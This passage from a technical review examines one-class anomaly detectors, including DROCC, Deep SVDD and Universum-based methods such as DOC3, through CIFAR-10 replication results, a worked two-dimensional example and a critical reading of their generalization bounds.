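Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *DROCC*, tackle collapse by generating artificial anomalies during training. DROCC stands for Deep Robust One-Class Classification. It trains an ordinary two-class classifier, with real normal samples in one class and altered copies of them in the other. After a few initial rounds on normal samples alone, training repeats these steps:

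1. Take a normal sample x and add a random perturbation h.
2. Compute the loss for labelling x + h as an anomaly, and change h slightly in the direction that increases this loss fastest. This moves x + h towards inputs that the network currently considers normal.
3. Rescale h so that its length lies between r and γr. With r = 8 and γ = 2, a perturbation of length 5 is too short and grows to 8, while one of length 20 shrinks to 16.
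4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times to find a point that the network is likely to get wrong.
5. Update the network to label x as normal and x + h as an anomaly.

The corresponding objective is

minimise λ‖W‖² + Σᵢ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), +1) + μ max ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), −1)]

where W now includes the weights of the final layer, ℓ is the standard classification loss known as cross-entropy, and the maximum runs over all points x̃ᵢ at a distance between r and γr from xᵢ. The constant μ sets the importance of the artificial anomalies.

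A collapsed network does badly on this objective because it must give x and x + h the same probability p of being normal. With μ = 1, the loss for the pair is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which has a minimum of 1.39 at p = ½. A network that separates the two can get close to zero.

The method assumes that normal data lie on a well-sampled, locally linear, low-dimensional manifold, which is a curved surface that looks flat up close. If photographs of good screws differed only in rotation and horizontal and vertical position, they would form a three-dimensional surface in a space with thousands of dimensions. Almost any direction away from one photograph would lead off the surface, so a point at distance r from it would almost certainly not be a possible photograph of a good screw.

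The original formulation required each artificial anomaly to be at least r away from every training sample. Checking this takes a lot of computation, so Goyal and colleagues enforce only the distance from the sample they are perturbing. An artificial anomaly could therefore coincide with another normal sample. They report that their search did not produce normal points in practice, but recommend weighting the artificial anomalies less as a precaution.

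Distance in pixels is also a poor guide to how serious a defect is. For CIFAR-10, Goyal and colleagues rescaled the pixel values so that one unit was about a quarter of the brightness range, then chose a radius for each class, from 8 for aeroplanes and cars to 40 for birds. A scratch that changes 20 pixels by one unit in all three colour channels is √60 ≈ 7.7 from the undamaged image. DROCC generates no anomalies within the radius, and 7.7 is below even the smallest radius, so the method does not directly train the network to reject such a scratch.

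Goyal and colleagues found that a large radius r leaves the boundary too loose, while a very small one makes training difficult and can lead to overfitting. Normal samples alone cannot show which radius catches the most anomalies. *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2024), which applies DROCC to particle collisions, used only the normal class for training, but it used known signals, examples of what the detector was supposed to find, during validation to stabilise the method and choose its settings.

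DROCC can work very well when the manifold assumption holds. In one test, the normal samples lay on a sine wave and the anomalies on a copy shifted vertically by 0.2. DROCC had an AUC of 96.8%, compared with 65.9% for Deep SVDD, while using the distance to the nearest training sample as the anomaly score gave 100%. When Goyal and colleagues added eight dimensions of random noise to a similar dataset, DROCC learned an inaccurate boundary because the noise dominated the distances. Their extension, DROCC-LF, uses negative examples to learn which dimensions to ignore.

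The search is slow because every step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres timed DROCC-LF with ten search steps and 350 epochs. A typical run took about 10⁴ seconds (nearly three hours), compared with about 10³ seconds (17 minutes) without the search. Plain DROCC uses a simpler rescaling step but the same kind of search, so the search probably slows it by a similar factor.

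### CIFAR-10 results and the failed replication

The papers on Deep SVDD, DROCC and DOC all report one-vs-rest tests on CIFAR-10 with small LeNet-type networks, a simple convolutional design from the 1990s. Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres also reran the code for the two older methods. The table gives the average AUC in percent for each normal class.

| Normal class | Deep SVDD, published | Deep SVDD, re-run | DROCC, published | DROCC, re-run | DOC |
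|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 61.7 | 61.0 | 81.7 | 79.2 | 76.8 |
| Car | 65.9 | 60.4 | 76.7 | 74.9 | 62.6 |
| Bird | 50.8 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 52.1 |
| Cat | 59.1 | 57.7 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 60.4 |
| Deer | 60.9 | 56.2 | 73.6 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Dog | 65.7 | 63.4 | 74.4 | 66.2 | 61.9 |
| Frog | 67.7 | 56.8 | 74.4 | 68.2 | 76.3 |
| Horse | 67.3 | 59.9 | 71.4 | 71.3 | 59.8 |
| Ship | 75.9 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
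| Truck | 73.1 | 66.9 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 74.9 |
| Mean | 64.8 | 60.8 | 74.2 | 70.0 | 66.0 |

The Deep SVDD columns refer to the plain version. The published soft-boundary scores are slightly lower, with a mean of 63.3%.

Deep SVDD's published mean on CIFAR-10 is 64.8%, the same as that of a kernel one-class support vector machine in the same paper. The comparison slightly favours the kernel method, because Ruff and colleagues chose its kernel width using some labelled test samples. On the simpler MNIST images of handwritten digits, Deep SVDD did better, averaging 94.8% against 91.3%. Ruff and colleagues suggest that shallow methods do well on some CIFAR-10 classes because the images share a global structure. Trucks, for example, usually appear with the street below and the sky above, so a detector may do well without recognising a truck.

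The re-run of Deep SVDD scored lower than the published figures in nine of the ten classes. Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres describe the results as very similar except for frogs and dogs, but the gap is 10.9 points for frogs, 7.4 for horses and 2.3 for dogs. They used the published figures in their main comparison anyway.

For DROCC, the re-run was within 3.5 points of the published score in six classes, but the result for ships fell from 80.0% to 62.4%, and the standard deviation across runs rose from 1.7 to 10.3 points. A difference in preprocessing does not explain the drop. The original code rescales pixels with averages computed from all ten classes, which a one-class detector should not have, so Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres replaced them with neutral values. When they used the original scaling, the result for ships was still only 63.6%.

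They did not establish the cause, but they found that the search in DROCC-LF was unstable. Each search step divides the gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest, by its length. If the gradient is almost zero, this division can produce extreme values. Plain DROCC also does this division, so the same instability could have contributed to the failure on ships.

DROCC's mean is 9.4 points higher than Deep SVDD's in the published results and 9.2 points higher in the re-runs, although Deep SVDD is clearly better on ships in the re-runs. DOC is harder to compare because its mean of 66.0% is probably optimistic. Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres report results for the best settings from a small search for each class, and acknowledge that this is far from practical without a validation set containing anomalies.

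Goyal and colleagues also tested how much the search contributes by instead placing artificial anomalies at random at the required distance. The mean AUC was 69.3%, compared with 74.2% for full DROCC and 64.8% for Deep SVDD, so almost half of the improvement over Deep SVDD remained without the search. The effect varied a lot between classes. Removing the search lowered the score for deer from 73.6% to 56.1% but did not change the score for ships.

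Even in 2020, none of these methods was the best available on this test. In the DROCC paper's results, GEOM, a method from 2018, averaged 86.0%. GEOM trains a network to recognise how an image has been flipped, shifted or rotated, and flags images on which the network fails. It lost its lead when Goyal and colleagues added flipped and slightly rotated images to the data, which made the original orientation harder to recognise. GEOM then averaged 69.1% and DROCC 71.6%. This second test is closer to the conditions in a factory where screws arrive at random angles.

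A larger network did not change the results much. On ten classes of high-resolution ImageNet photographs, using the more modern MobileNetV2 architecture, DROCC averaged 72.8% and Deep SVDD 63.3%.

### Features from a pretrained network

Another option is to take a network already trained to classify a large collection of images, remove its final layer and use the remaining features unchanged. Perera and Patel described this approach in 2018, with a one-class support vector machine, Support Vector Data Description or nearest neighbours as the final detector. Because the one-class loss does not alter the features, it cannot make them collapse. Training the hinge boundary is again a convex problem, and the relationship between C and ν from the previous section applies exactly.

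Fixed features bring back the limitations of a fixed φ, including a normal region that is a half-space with no boundary on its far side. A network trained to tell dogs from lorries may have learned to ignore scratches, because a scratch does not change the class. Perera and Patel note that merely extracting features does not directly make them compact for the normal class. Fine-tuning the network on good screws might help, but collapse becomes possible again if the one-class loss is the only objective.

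Pretrained features also change what a CIFAR-10 score means. If the pretraining set contained labelled animals and vehicles, the network has already learned to distinguish the normal class from many of the test anomalies. A detector trained only on photographs of aeroplanes may therefore use features learned partly from frogs and trucks. A high AUC would then be useful evidence that the detector can find anomalies from categories in the pretraining data, but weaker evidence that it can find defects or objects those data did not cover.

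Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres deliberately chose a basic network, LeNet, to separate the effect of the loss from improvements due to the architecture. Their comparison is informative about training losses for small networks without pretraining, but it doesn't show the limit of what current detectors can achieve. A plant choosing a detector today would need to compare these methods with a strong pretrained network on its own screws and a realistic set of defects.

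## Samples that belong to neither class

The detectors described so far learn only from normal samples and, in DROCC's case, artificial anomalies built from them. But the screw factory's pictures of bottles also contain some information about which features of its images vary for reasons unrelated to scratches. Vladimir Vapnik, co-inventor of the support vector machine, proposed a way to use such samples in two-class classifiers and called a collection of them the Universum.

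The standard example is telling handwritten 5s from 8s. Handwritten letters belong to neither class, but people write them with the same pens and similar strokes.

### The Universum in two-class learning

A huge number of hyperplanes may correctly separate a small training set, such as ten images of the digit 5 and ten of the digit 8. An ordinary support vector machine picks the one with the widest gap between the classes, a rule that takes no account of what the images show. *Inference with the Universum* (Weston, Collobert and colleagues, 2006) describes Vapnik's alternative, which groups together all boundaries that give the training samples the same labels. A Universum sample, such as the letter "a" here, belongs to neither class. It contradicts a group if some boundaries in the group put it with the 5s and others put it with the 8s. Vapnik's principle is to prefer the group with the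 most contradictions, because a good group should not settle which side such a sample falls on.

Instead of counting contradictions, Weston and colleagues keep Universum samples close to the boundary, where a small change in the classifier is enough to switch their side. Their method, the U-SVM, solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)) + C_U Σⱼ max(0, |f(xⱼ*)| − ε)

The label yᵢ is +1 for a 5 and −1 for an 8, the xⱼ* are the Universum samples, and f(x) = wᵀx + b has its boundary at zero. With ε = 0.1, a letter that scores 0.4 or −0.4 adds 0.3 to the last sum, and one that scores 0.05 adds nothing. This penalty is the sum of two hinge losses, so ordinary software can minimise it if the user enters every Universum sample twice, once with each label. *Sparse Universum Quadratic Surface Support Vector Machine Models for Binary Classification* (Moosaei, Mousavi and colleagues, 2021) uses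 the same technique for classifiers with curved boundaries.

The new term changes which features the classifier relies on. The effect is easiest to calculate with a squared penalty, f(x*)², which Weston and colleagues also consider. If the Universum samples have mean zero and covariance matrix M, the average penalty is

wᵀMw + b².

Suppose the letters have two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.25. The penalty is then w₁² + 0.0625w₂² + b², so a weight on the first feature adds 16 times as much to the penalty as the same weight on the second. The penalty therefore discourages large weights on features that vary a lot among the letters. If the Universum samples vary equally in every direction, wᵀMw is a multiple of the usual ‖w‖² and adds no information about the domain.

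*An Analysis of Inference with the Universum* (Chapelle, Agarwal and colleagues, 2007) connects the method to a support vector machine in a projected subspace. When ε is zero and C_U is very large, every Universum sample has to score zero, if possible. Subtracting the scores of two such samples gives wᵀ(x₁* − x₂*) = 0, so w ignores every direction in which Universum samples differ from each other. This is equivalent to removing those directions from the data before training. If the samples differ in all directions, only w = 0 satisfies the condition and the classifier is useless, so C_U has to stay moderate. The paper also links the method to Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction that separates the class averages widely relative to the spread of the data, and to oriented principal component analysis, which compares the variation of a signal with that of noise.

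Weston and colleagues tested several kinds of Universum on the task of telling 5 from 8. The table shows test errors in percent.

| Universum | 500 training digits | 3,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 0.83 |
| Uniform random noise | 1.95 | 0.82 |
| Each pixel drawn from its distribution in the training set | 1.72 | 0.64 |
| Averages of a random 5 and a random 8 | 1.68 | 0.57 |
| The other eight digits | 1.60 | 0.55 |

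A Universum of random noise, included to check whether just any extra data would help, made almost no difference. The choice of digit also mattered. With 1,000 training digits, a Universum of 3s cut the error from 1.19% to 0.62%, while 7s cut it only to 1.08%. A 3 shares many strokes with both a 5 and an 8, so the penalty reduces the weight on strokes that do not distinguish them. With only 200 training digits, however, 3s barely helped, 6s cut the error from 3.03% to 2.40%, and 2s and 7s raised it slightly. On a task with news articles, articles from a related category cut the error from 21.1% to 15.7% with 50 training documents but had no effect with 1,000.

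The idea extends to more than two classes. In *Multiclass Universum SVM*, Dhar, Cherkassky and Shah (2018) use letters as the Universum for all ten digits and penalise a letter whenever any class score is more than Δ below the highest. With Δ = 0, a letter avoids the penalty only if all ten scores are equal. With two classes, the method reduces to the U-SVM. An earlier version, in *Universum Learning for Multiclass SVM* (Dhar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2016), classifies speed-limit signs for 30, 70 and 80, with no-entry and roadworks signs as the Universum.

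### Why one class needs a new definition

In these methods, a Universum sample should lie between the known classes. For example, a letter should fall near the boundary between the digits 5 and 8, because both labels would be wrong.

A one-class detector for screws separates good screws from everything else, including bottles, so it is correct when it rejects a bottle. A bottle belongs to neither class only if the second class is narrower, such as "scratched screws". But the training set contains no scratched screws, so the detector cannot learn from the data where that second class lies.

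One paper treats Universum samples as points to reject, while another from the same line of research places them exactly on the boundary.

### First answer: push the samples out

Users of one-class learning want few missed anomalies at a given false alarm rate, but Dhar and Cherkassky (2019) argue in *Single Class Universum-SVM* that no method can minimise misses when the anomalies' distribution is completely unknown. They suspect that many reports of superior performance show only that an algorithm happened to suit a particular dataset. Universum samples could supply some of the missing information. In this version, they must come from the same domain as the normal data and must not follow the normal class's distribution, but they may follow that of the anomalies.

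For Dhar and Cherkassky, a contradiction is a Universum sample that falls on the wrong side of the boundary for a normal sample. They solve

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − wᵀxᵢ) + C_U Σⱼ max(0, wᵀxⱼ* − ε)

and set ε = 0. A good screw should score at least 1 and a bottle at most 0, which leaves a gap between them.

To use existing software, Dhar and Cherkassky reflect every normal sample through the origin, label the copies −1 and run the two-class U-SVM. That method also penalises Universum samples that score below −ε, which pulls their scores up towards zero. This extra constraint has an effect whenever a Universum sample would otherwise score below −ε, although Dhar and Cherkassky say that it has none.

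The ratio C_U/C is chosen without using any anomalies. C is fixed first, which sets the false alarm rate, and the ratio is then set to the largest value that does not increase this rate on held-out normal samples. This procedure prevents the Universum term from causing more normal samples to be flagged as anomalies, but it doesn't show how many anomalies the detector will miss.

In the test on handwritten digits, 0 was the normal class and the Universum was 1,000 images of either 1s or 2s. The table shows miss rates at ν = 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%. All three detectors had a false alarm rate of 1.8% on test images.

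| Anomalies in the test | No Universum | 1s as Universum | 2s as Universum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 to 9 | 69% | 56% | 69% |
| Digit 1 | 4.1% | 0.6% | not tested |
| Digit 2 | 79% | not tested | 72% |

The 1s helped to catch digits that were in neither the training set nor the Universum. The 2s did not, and Dhar and Cherkassky suggest that this is because 2s look too much like 0s. At ν = 2⁻⁴, with a false alarm rate of 6.5%, the detectors missed 43% of digits 3 to 9 with or without a Universum. Going from the strict to the loose setting of ν therefore reduced misses by more than the Universum did, but it also caused more false alarms.

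### Second answer: hold the samples on the boundary

Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres keep closer to Vapnik's original idea. In their Definition 2, the detector's decision rule h gives each input the label +1 for normal or −1 for anomalous. Training uses n normal samples and m Universum samples that are neither normal nor anomalous, and it has two goals. The first is to minimise errors on future normal samples and anomalies. The second is to maximise the probability

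P[h(x*) ∉ {−1, +1}],

which is the chance that a Universum sample gets neither label. Unlike Dhar and Cherkassky's version, this definition excludes Universum samples that follow the distribution of the anomalies. Bottles qualify as long as "anomalous" means a damaged screw and no bottle is expected on the screw line.

The definition has an obvious difficulty, because h always outputs one of the two labels. The usual rule is +1 if f(x) ≥ 1 and −1 otherwise, which leaves no third option. The proof of Proposition 2 gets around this by introducing a stricter rule, g:

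- g(x) = +1 if f(x) > 1
- g(x) = −1 if f(x) < 1

This rule assigns no label when f(x) = 1. Whenever g assigns a label, h assigns the same one, so h leaves no more samples unlabelled than g. The share that g leaves unlabelled is largest when every Universum sample satisfies f(x*) = 1. The proposition's conclusion is that maximum contradiction is possible when Universum samples lie exactly on the decision boundary.

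The proof gives an upper limit for h, but h never comes near it. h labels every sample and accepts a bottle exactly on the boundary as a good screw. The result really describes g. A bottle that scores 0.999 also gets the same label, −1, as one that scores −5, so the proposition gives no reason to prefer a bottle near the boundary to one far away. Weston and colleagues' argument does give a reason, because a small change in w can move a nearby sample to the other side.

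### The DOC3 loss

Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres relax the exact condition and solve

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − f(xᵢ)) + C_U Σⱼ max(0, |1 − f(xⱼ*)| − Δ)

In a deep network, the first term covers all the weights, and training also adjusts the features. This version is called DOC3, for deep one-class classification using contradictions.

The table compares the penalties for a normal sample and for a Universum sample under the two methods, with ε = Δ = 0.

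| Score | Normal sample | Universum sample, Dhar and Cherkassky | Universum sample, DOC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

DOC3 treats bottles and good screws differently only when they score above 1. Below 1, it penalises both in exactly the same way, so a bottle that the detector already rejects with a score of 0.3 adds a penalty that moves it towards acceptance. This makes sense if the bottles are meant to teach the detector which features to ignore, but not if the detector is supposed to reject bottles.

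The absolute value is awkward to optimise, so Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres split the penalty into two hinges, as Weston and colleagues did:

max(0, |1 − f| − Δ) = max(0, (1 − Δ) − f) + max(0, f − (1 + Δ))

The first hinge treats the Universum sample as normal and penalizes scores below 1 − Δ, while the second treats it as negative and penalizes scores above 1 + Δ. With Δ = 0.2, a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.3 from the first hinge, a score of 1.1 gives no loss, and a score of 1.6 gives a loss of 0.4 from the second. Both hinges are convex, so the whole problem stays convex when the features are fixed.

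Three constants control the result:

- C is the penalty for leaving normal samples outside, as in the plain hinge detector.
- C_U is the penalty for moving Universum samples off the boundary. At C_U = 0, the method is the plain hinge detector again.
- Δ is the distance from the boundary, measured in score, at which the penalty begins. As Δ grows without limit, the Universum samples stop having any effect.

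Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres set Δ = 0 throughout because tuning it made very little difference. The ratio C_U/C mattered much more, especially for classes such as cars, deer, dogs and frogs on CIFAR-10. They recommend values between 0.01 and 2, but the ratios they selected for different datasets range from 10⁻⁵ to 5. The right ratio also depends on the number of samples, because the loss sums over samples. With 10 normal samples, 1,000 Universum samples and C_U = C, the Universum sum has a hundred times as many terms as the normal sum. Dhar, Cherkassky and Shah correct for this in the multiclass method by fixing the ratio so that both groups contribute equally.

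Weston and colleagues could tune their constants on a validation set with examples of both classes. A one-class detector normally has no anomalies to tune on, and Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres call the choice of C_U an open research problem. Dhar and Cherkassky's procedure of raising the ratio until false alarms increase could be a starting point, but the largest ratio that doesn't increase false alarms may not be the most useful one.

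### DOC3 and feature collapse

With this loss, the extra samples do not prevent feature collapse. If a collapsed network gives every image a score of exactly 1, the normal samples have zero hinge loss and the Universum samples are exactly on the boundary, so both sums are zero.

Dhar and Cherkassky's penalty would rule out this collapse in a deep network. If a collapsed network gives every image the same score a, between 0 and 1, each normal sample has a loss of 1 − a and each Universum sample has a loss of a. At least one of the two losses is therefore always positive.

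DOC3 allows collapse, but training does not have to end there. In Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres's tests on textures, the features of normal images and random noise were much less alike after DOC3 training than after plain hinge training. The loss itself does not explain this difference, so the cause must lie in the starting weights, the penalty on the weights, the architecture or the path that training takes.

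They also combined the DOC3 loss with DROCC-LF, which extends DROCC. This version does penalise a network that gives every image a score of 1, because such a network mislabels the artificial anomalies.

### A two-dimensional example

Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres illustrate their method with synthetic data that have two features. The data form three groups, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25 in the first feature and 1 in the second.

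| Group | Mean of first feature | Mean of second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Normal class | 1 | 1 |
| Anomalies | 0.25 | 1 |
| Contradictions | 0.75 | 6 |

Only the first feature separates normal samples from anomalies. The training set has ten normal samples and 1,000 contradictions, and the test set has 1,000 normal samples and 1,000 anomalies. The plain hinge detector accepts all the normal samples but does poorly on the test as a whole. Adding the contradictions makes the boundary more vertical, so that it depends mainly on the first feature, and improves the test result.

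The contradictions push the boundary toward an exactly vertical line at 0.75, where w = (4/3, 0) and the average contradiction scores 1. This line is one standard deviation below the normal mean and two above the anomaly mean, so it accepts about 84% of normal samples and rejects about 98% of anomalies.

The contradictions push the solution toward this direction because their values on the second feature are so high. Raising the second weight from 0 to 0.1 increases the average contradiction's score from 1 to 1.6. Lowering the first weight to 0.53 would bring that score back to 1, but the average normal sample would then score only 0.63 and the detector would reject it. The best way to fit both groups is to give the second feature little weight.

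With more normal samples, the plain hinge loss would tend to do the same. Normal samples vary four times as much in the second feature as in the first, so relying on the second puts more of them below 1. Ten samples show this pattern only roughly, and the contradictions make up for some of the missing data. This fits the result on news articles, where the benefit of the Universum disappeared as the training set grew.

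### Moving the contradictions

The example conveniently places the contradictions between the other two groups on the first axis. The next table shows how much the result depends on this position when their centre moves left or right but stays at 6 on the second axis. Each case assumes a vertical boundary through the centre.

| Centre of contradictions | Normal samples accepted | Anomalies rejected |
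|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 6) | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| (0.50, 6) | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| (0.75, 6) | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| (1.00, 6) | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| (1.25, 6) | 15.9% | almost 100% |

In every row, the contradictions are far from both groups and meet Definition 2, but the detectors range from one that misses half the anomalies to one that rejects most normal samples. In actual training, the hinge loss on the normal samples would penalise the last boundary, with a strength that depends on C and C_U. A centre at (−0.5, 6) gives an even worse detector. The origin must always be on the rejected side, so a vertical boundary through this centre requires w₁ = −2. The detector then accepts only inputs to the left of −0.5, which excludes practically all normal samples.

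The AUC, however, is 98.3% in all five rows, because only the threshold changes. The plant could correct the threshold with a fresh batch of good screws, so in this example the contradictions are useful only for their effect on the direction of w.

For that purpose, it makes little difference whether the contradictions lie exactly on the boundary. The weights (4/3, −1/6) give the average contradiction a score of 0, as Dhar and Cherkassky's method requires, and the AUC is still 97.1%. However, the vertical boundary accepts half of the contradictions, while the tilted one accepts about 0.4%. If a bottle might end up on the screw line, the detector with the tilted boundary is clearly preferable.

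The most important assumption is that the anomalies differ from the normal samples in a feature that the contradictions do not train the detector to ignore. Suppose that only the anomalies in the original example move, so that their centre is at (1, −2) instead of (0.25, 1). The contradictions still belong to neither class. The training data are the same, so training produces the same detector, and the ideal vertical boundary now accepts 84% of the anomalies. Its AUC is 50%, although the second feature alone would give 98.3%, because training with the contradictions makes the detector ignore the second feature, which is now the only one that separates the anomalies from the normal samples.

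Definition 2 does not exclude this case. It requires the Universum samples to be neither normal nor anomalous, but the method also needs them to differ from normal samples in ways that are irrelevant to the anomalies. A plant cannot check this without knowing something about its defects. If its bottles differ from good screws mainly in colour, training on them could help the detector find scratches but make it worse at finding rust.

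## What the generalization bounds prove

Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres support DOC3 with two theorems as well as experiments. Theorem 1 bounds how often a one-class detector flags new normal inputs. Theorem 2 compares the functions that training can choose from with and without Universum samples, and they take this as a reason to expect better generalization when the samples are used. Both theorems depend on a measure of how flexible a class of functions is.

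### Fitting random signs

That measure is the empirical Rademacher complexity. Suppose the plant has n photographs of good screws and flips a coin for each one, writing σᵢ = 1 for heads and −1 for tails. It then searches a class F of scoring functions for the one whose scores best match the coins:

R̂ₙ(F) = average over all coin flips of the largest |(2/n) Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ)| for any f in F

*A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) explains that a richer class is more likely to contain a function that matches a random sequence of signs. The coin flips carry no information about screws, so a class that can match them can also fit accidents of the training set. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) also interprets the photographs with heads as a make-believe training set and those with tails as a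 make-believe test set. The complexity then measures how much a function's results on the two sets can differ by chance.

For scores f(x) = wᵀφ(x) with ‖w‖ ≤ Λ, the w that best fits random signs σᵢ points along the signed sum of the feature vectors. It gives (2Λ/n)‖Σᵢ σᵢφ(xᵢ)‖, and the complexity is the average of this value over the signs. If two samples have identical feature vectors of length 1, the signed vectors cancel half the time and give 2Λ otherwise, so the complexity is Λ. If the vectors are perpendicular instead, every choice of signs gives √2Λ, so the class fits random signs better when the samples differ.

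With n feature vectors of length 1, the complexity is at most 2Λ/√n, so quadrupling the number of samples halves this bound. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) gives norm-limited kernel classes as a typical example of classes whose complexity shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

### Theorem 1: a limit on false alarms

Assume that the n training samples are independent draws from the normal class. Then, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the training set, every f in F satisfies

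P[f(x) < 1 − κ] ≤ (1/(κn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ + (2/κ) R̂ₙ(F) + 3√(ln(2/η)/(2n))

Here x is a new normal input, and ξᵢ = max(0, 1 − f(xᵢ)) is the hinge loss on training sample i. The left side is the false alarm rate when the detector's threshold is lowered from 1 to 1 − κ, which slightly enlarges the region it accepts. The first term on the right measures how badly the detector fits its training data, the second measures the flexibility of the class, and the third accounts for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative.

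The constant κ comes from the proof. A false alarm is a yes-or-no event, which is hard to analyse directly, so Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres replace it with a ramp that is 0 for scores above 1 and climbs to 1 as the score falls to 1 − κ. The ramp has slope 1/κ, so a smaller κ makes its value more sensitive to small changes in the score. Bounds for ordinary classifiers behave similarly. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), the complexity term is inversely proportional to the margin. At κ = 0 the right side of Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres's bound is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the threshold of 1 that the detector uses. At κ = 1 the threshold is 0, so even the origin counts as normal.

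Schölkopf and colleagues had already proved a bound of this kind for an enlarged region, using a different measure of capacity. Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres point out that their own bound depends on κ only through 1/κ, while the older one contains a 1/κ² term.

The numbers are large even in a favourable case. Suppose the hinge loss is zero on all the training data, the feature vectors have length 1, κ = 0.5 and η = 0.05. Λ must then be at least 1, since a shorter w could not give any sample a score of 1. The table takes Λ = 1 and uses the limit 2Λ/√n for the complexity.

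| Normal training samples | Complexity term | Third term | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 253% | 129% | none |
| 280 | 48% | 24% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 11% | 6% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 3.8% |

The two-dimensional example has ten normal training samples, and carpet has 280 training images. For carpet, the theorem's upper limit on the share of good pieces flagged is nearly three quarters. Bounds of this type are commonly this loose, which does not mean that the detector is bad. The plant would usually get a much better estimate of the detector's false alarm rate by testing it on a fresh batch of good screws.

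The theorem holds for every function in the class, no matter how it was found. In their texture tests, Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres replaced the hinge on normal samples with softplus, a smooth curve that lies above it, and the bound still applies. However, the class and κ must be fixed in advance. Training with a penalty on ‖w‖² does not set Λ beforehand, and computing Λ from the trained detector would require an extra step in the proof.

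### Misses stay unbounded

If a share q of future inputs are anomalies, a detector's overall error is

(1 − q) × false alarm rate + q × miss rate.

Theorem 1 bounds only the false alarm rate, measured at the lower threshold. Every probability in it refers to normal inputs, so the formula is the same for any kind of anomaly.

The earlier detector that accepts any photograph with an average brightness of at least 0.3 shows how little this guarantees. Its linear score has one feature and w = 3.33. For 100,000 photographs and κ = 0.5, Theorem 1 limits its false alarm rate to just under 10%. The limit is correct, since the lowered threshold accepts every photograph with a brightness of at least 0.15. However, the accepted photographs include practically all those of scratched screws.

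Lowering the threshold can cause misses, as it did for the six screws with made-up scores. A larger κ therefore makes the bound smaller but may make the detector worse.

Refining the proof cannot fix this without an assumption about the anomalies, because all of them might lie inside whatever region the detector accepts. The same difficulty underlies formal impossibility results for OOD detection.

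### Theorem 2: fewer functions to choose from

Theorem 2 compares two classes. The first, F_ind, contains all scores wᵀφ(x) with ‖w‖ ≤ Λ. The second, F_univ, contains only those that also satisfy

|wᵀφ(x*) − 1| ≤ Δ for every possible Universum sample x*.

Part 1 states that R̂ₙ(F_univ) ≤ R̂ₙ(F_ind). This holds because every function in F_univ is also in F_ind, and removing functions from a class cannot improve its best match to a set of random signs.

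This argument works for any extra constraint, sensible or not. Requiring a known scratched screw to score exactly 1 would also leave a subset of the functions, so the complexity could not rise, but every remaining detector would accept that screw. *Universum Prescription* (2015), which trains classifiers with unlabelled data, similarly justifies its method by arguing that prescribing the same constant output for all the extra samples should reduce the complexity. Here too, lower complexity does not show that the remaining functions are the right ones.

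A smaller class can also fit the normal data worse, which raises the first term of Theorem 1, perhaps by more than the complexity term falls. Part 1 therefore does not prove that the whole bound improves.

The constraint is also stricter than DOC3's training, which only penalises Universum samples that lie off the boundary. In the two-dimensional example, wᵀu = 1 can hold for all contradictions u only if they lie on one straight line. The 1,000 contradictions are scattered around a centre, so no w satisfies the constraint when Δ = 0. F_univ is then empty, and the theorem does not cover the detector that DOC3 finds.

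### The formula in Part 2

Part 2 puts numbers on the comparison for a fixed feature map. Write zᵢ for the features of the n normal samples and uⱼ for those of m Universum samples. Without the constraint,

R̂ₙ(F_ind) ≤ (2Λ/n) √(Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖²).

With it, the limit is the same expression multiplied by

min over γ ≥ 0 of K(γ) × √(1 − Σ(γ)),

where γ is a free constant in the proof and

K(γ) = √(1 + 2γm(Δ² + 1)/Λ²).

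Σ(γ) is the name of a single number, which Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres define with matrices. Written out, it is

Σ(γ) = γ Σᵢⱼ (zᵢᵀuⱼ)² / [Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖² × (m + γ Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖²)].

It grows as the normal and Universum features become more aligned. For very large γ, it becomes the length-weighted average of the squared cosine between them, the correlation that Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres measured in their texture tests.

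At γ = 0, K is 1 and Σ is 0, so the factor is 1. The minimum can therefore never exceed 1. Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres conclude that the limit with Universum samples is "always smaller", but the argument shows only that it is never larger. With Δ = 0, it is strictly smaller exactly when

Σᵢⱼ (zᵢᵀuⱼ)² / (m Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖²) > 2m/Λ².

The left side measures the overlap between the two sets of features. If the overlap is too small, the best choice is γ = 0 and the formula gives no improvement.

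### One normal sample and one Universum sample

The smallest case has one normal feature vector z = (1, 0) and one Universum vector u of length 1, with Δ = 0 and Λ² = 10. Without the constraint, the complexity is 2√10 ≈ 6.32.

If u = (0, 1), the two vectors are perpendicular and Σ(γ) = 0 for every γ. The factor is √(1 + 0.2γ), which is smallest at γ = 0, so a positive γ gives no improvement.

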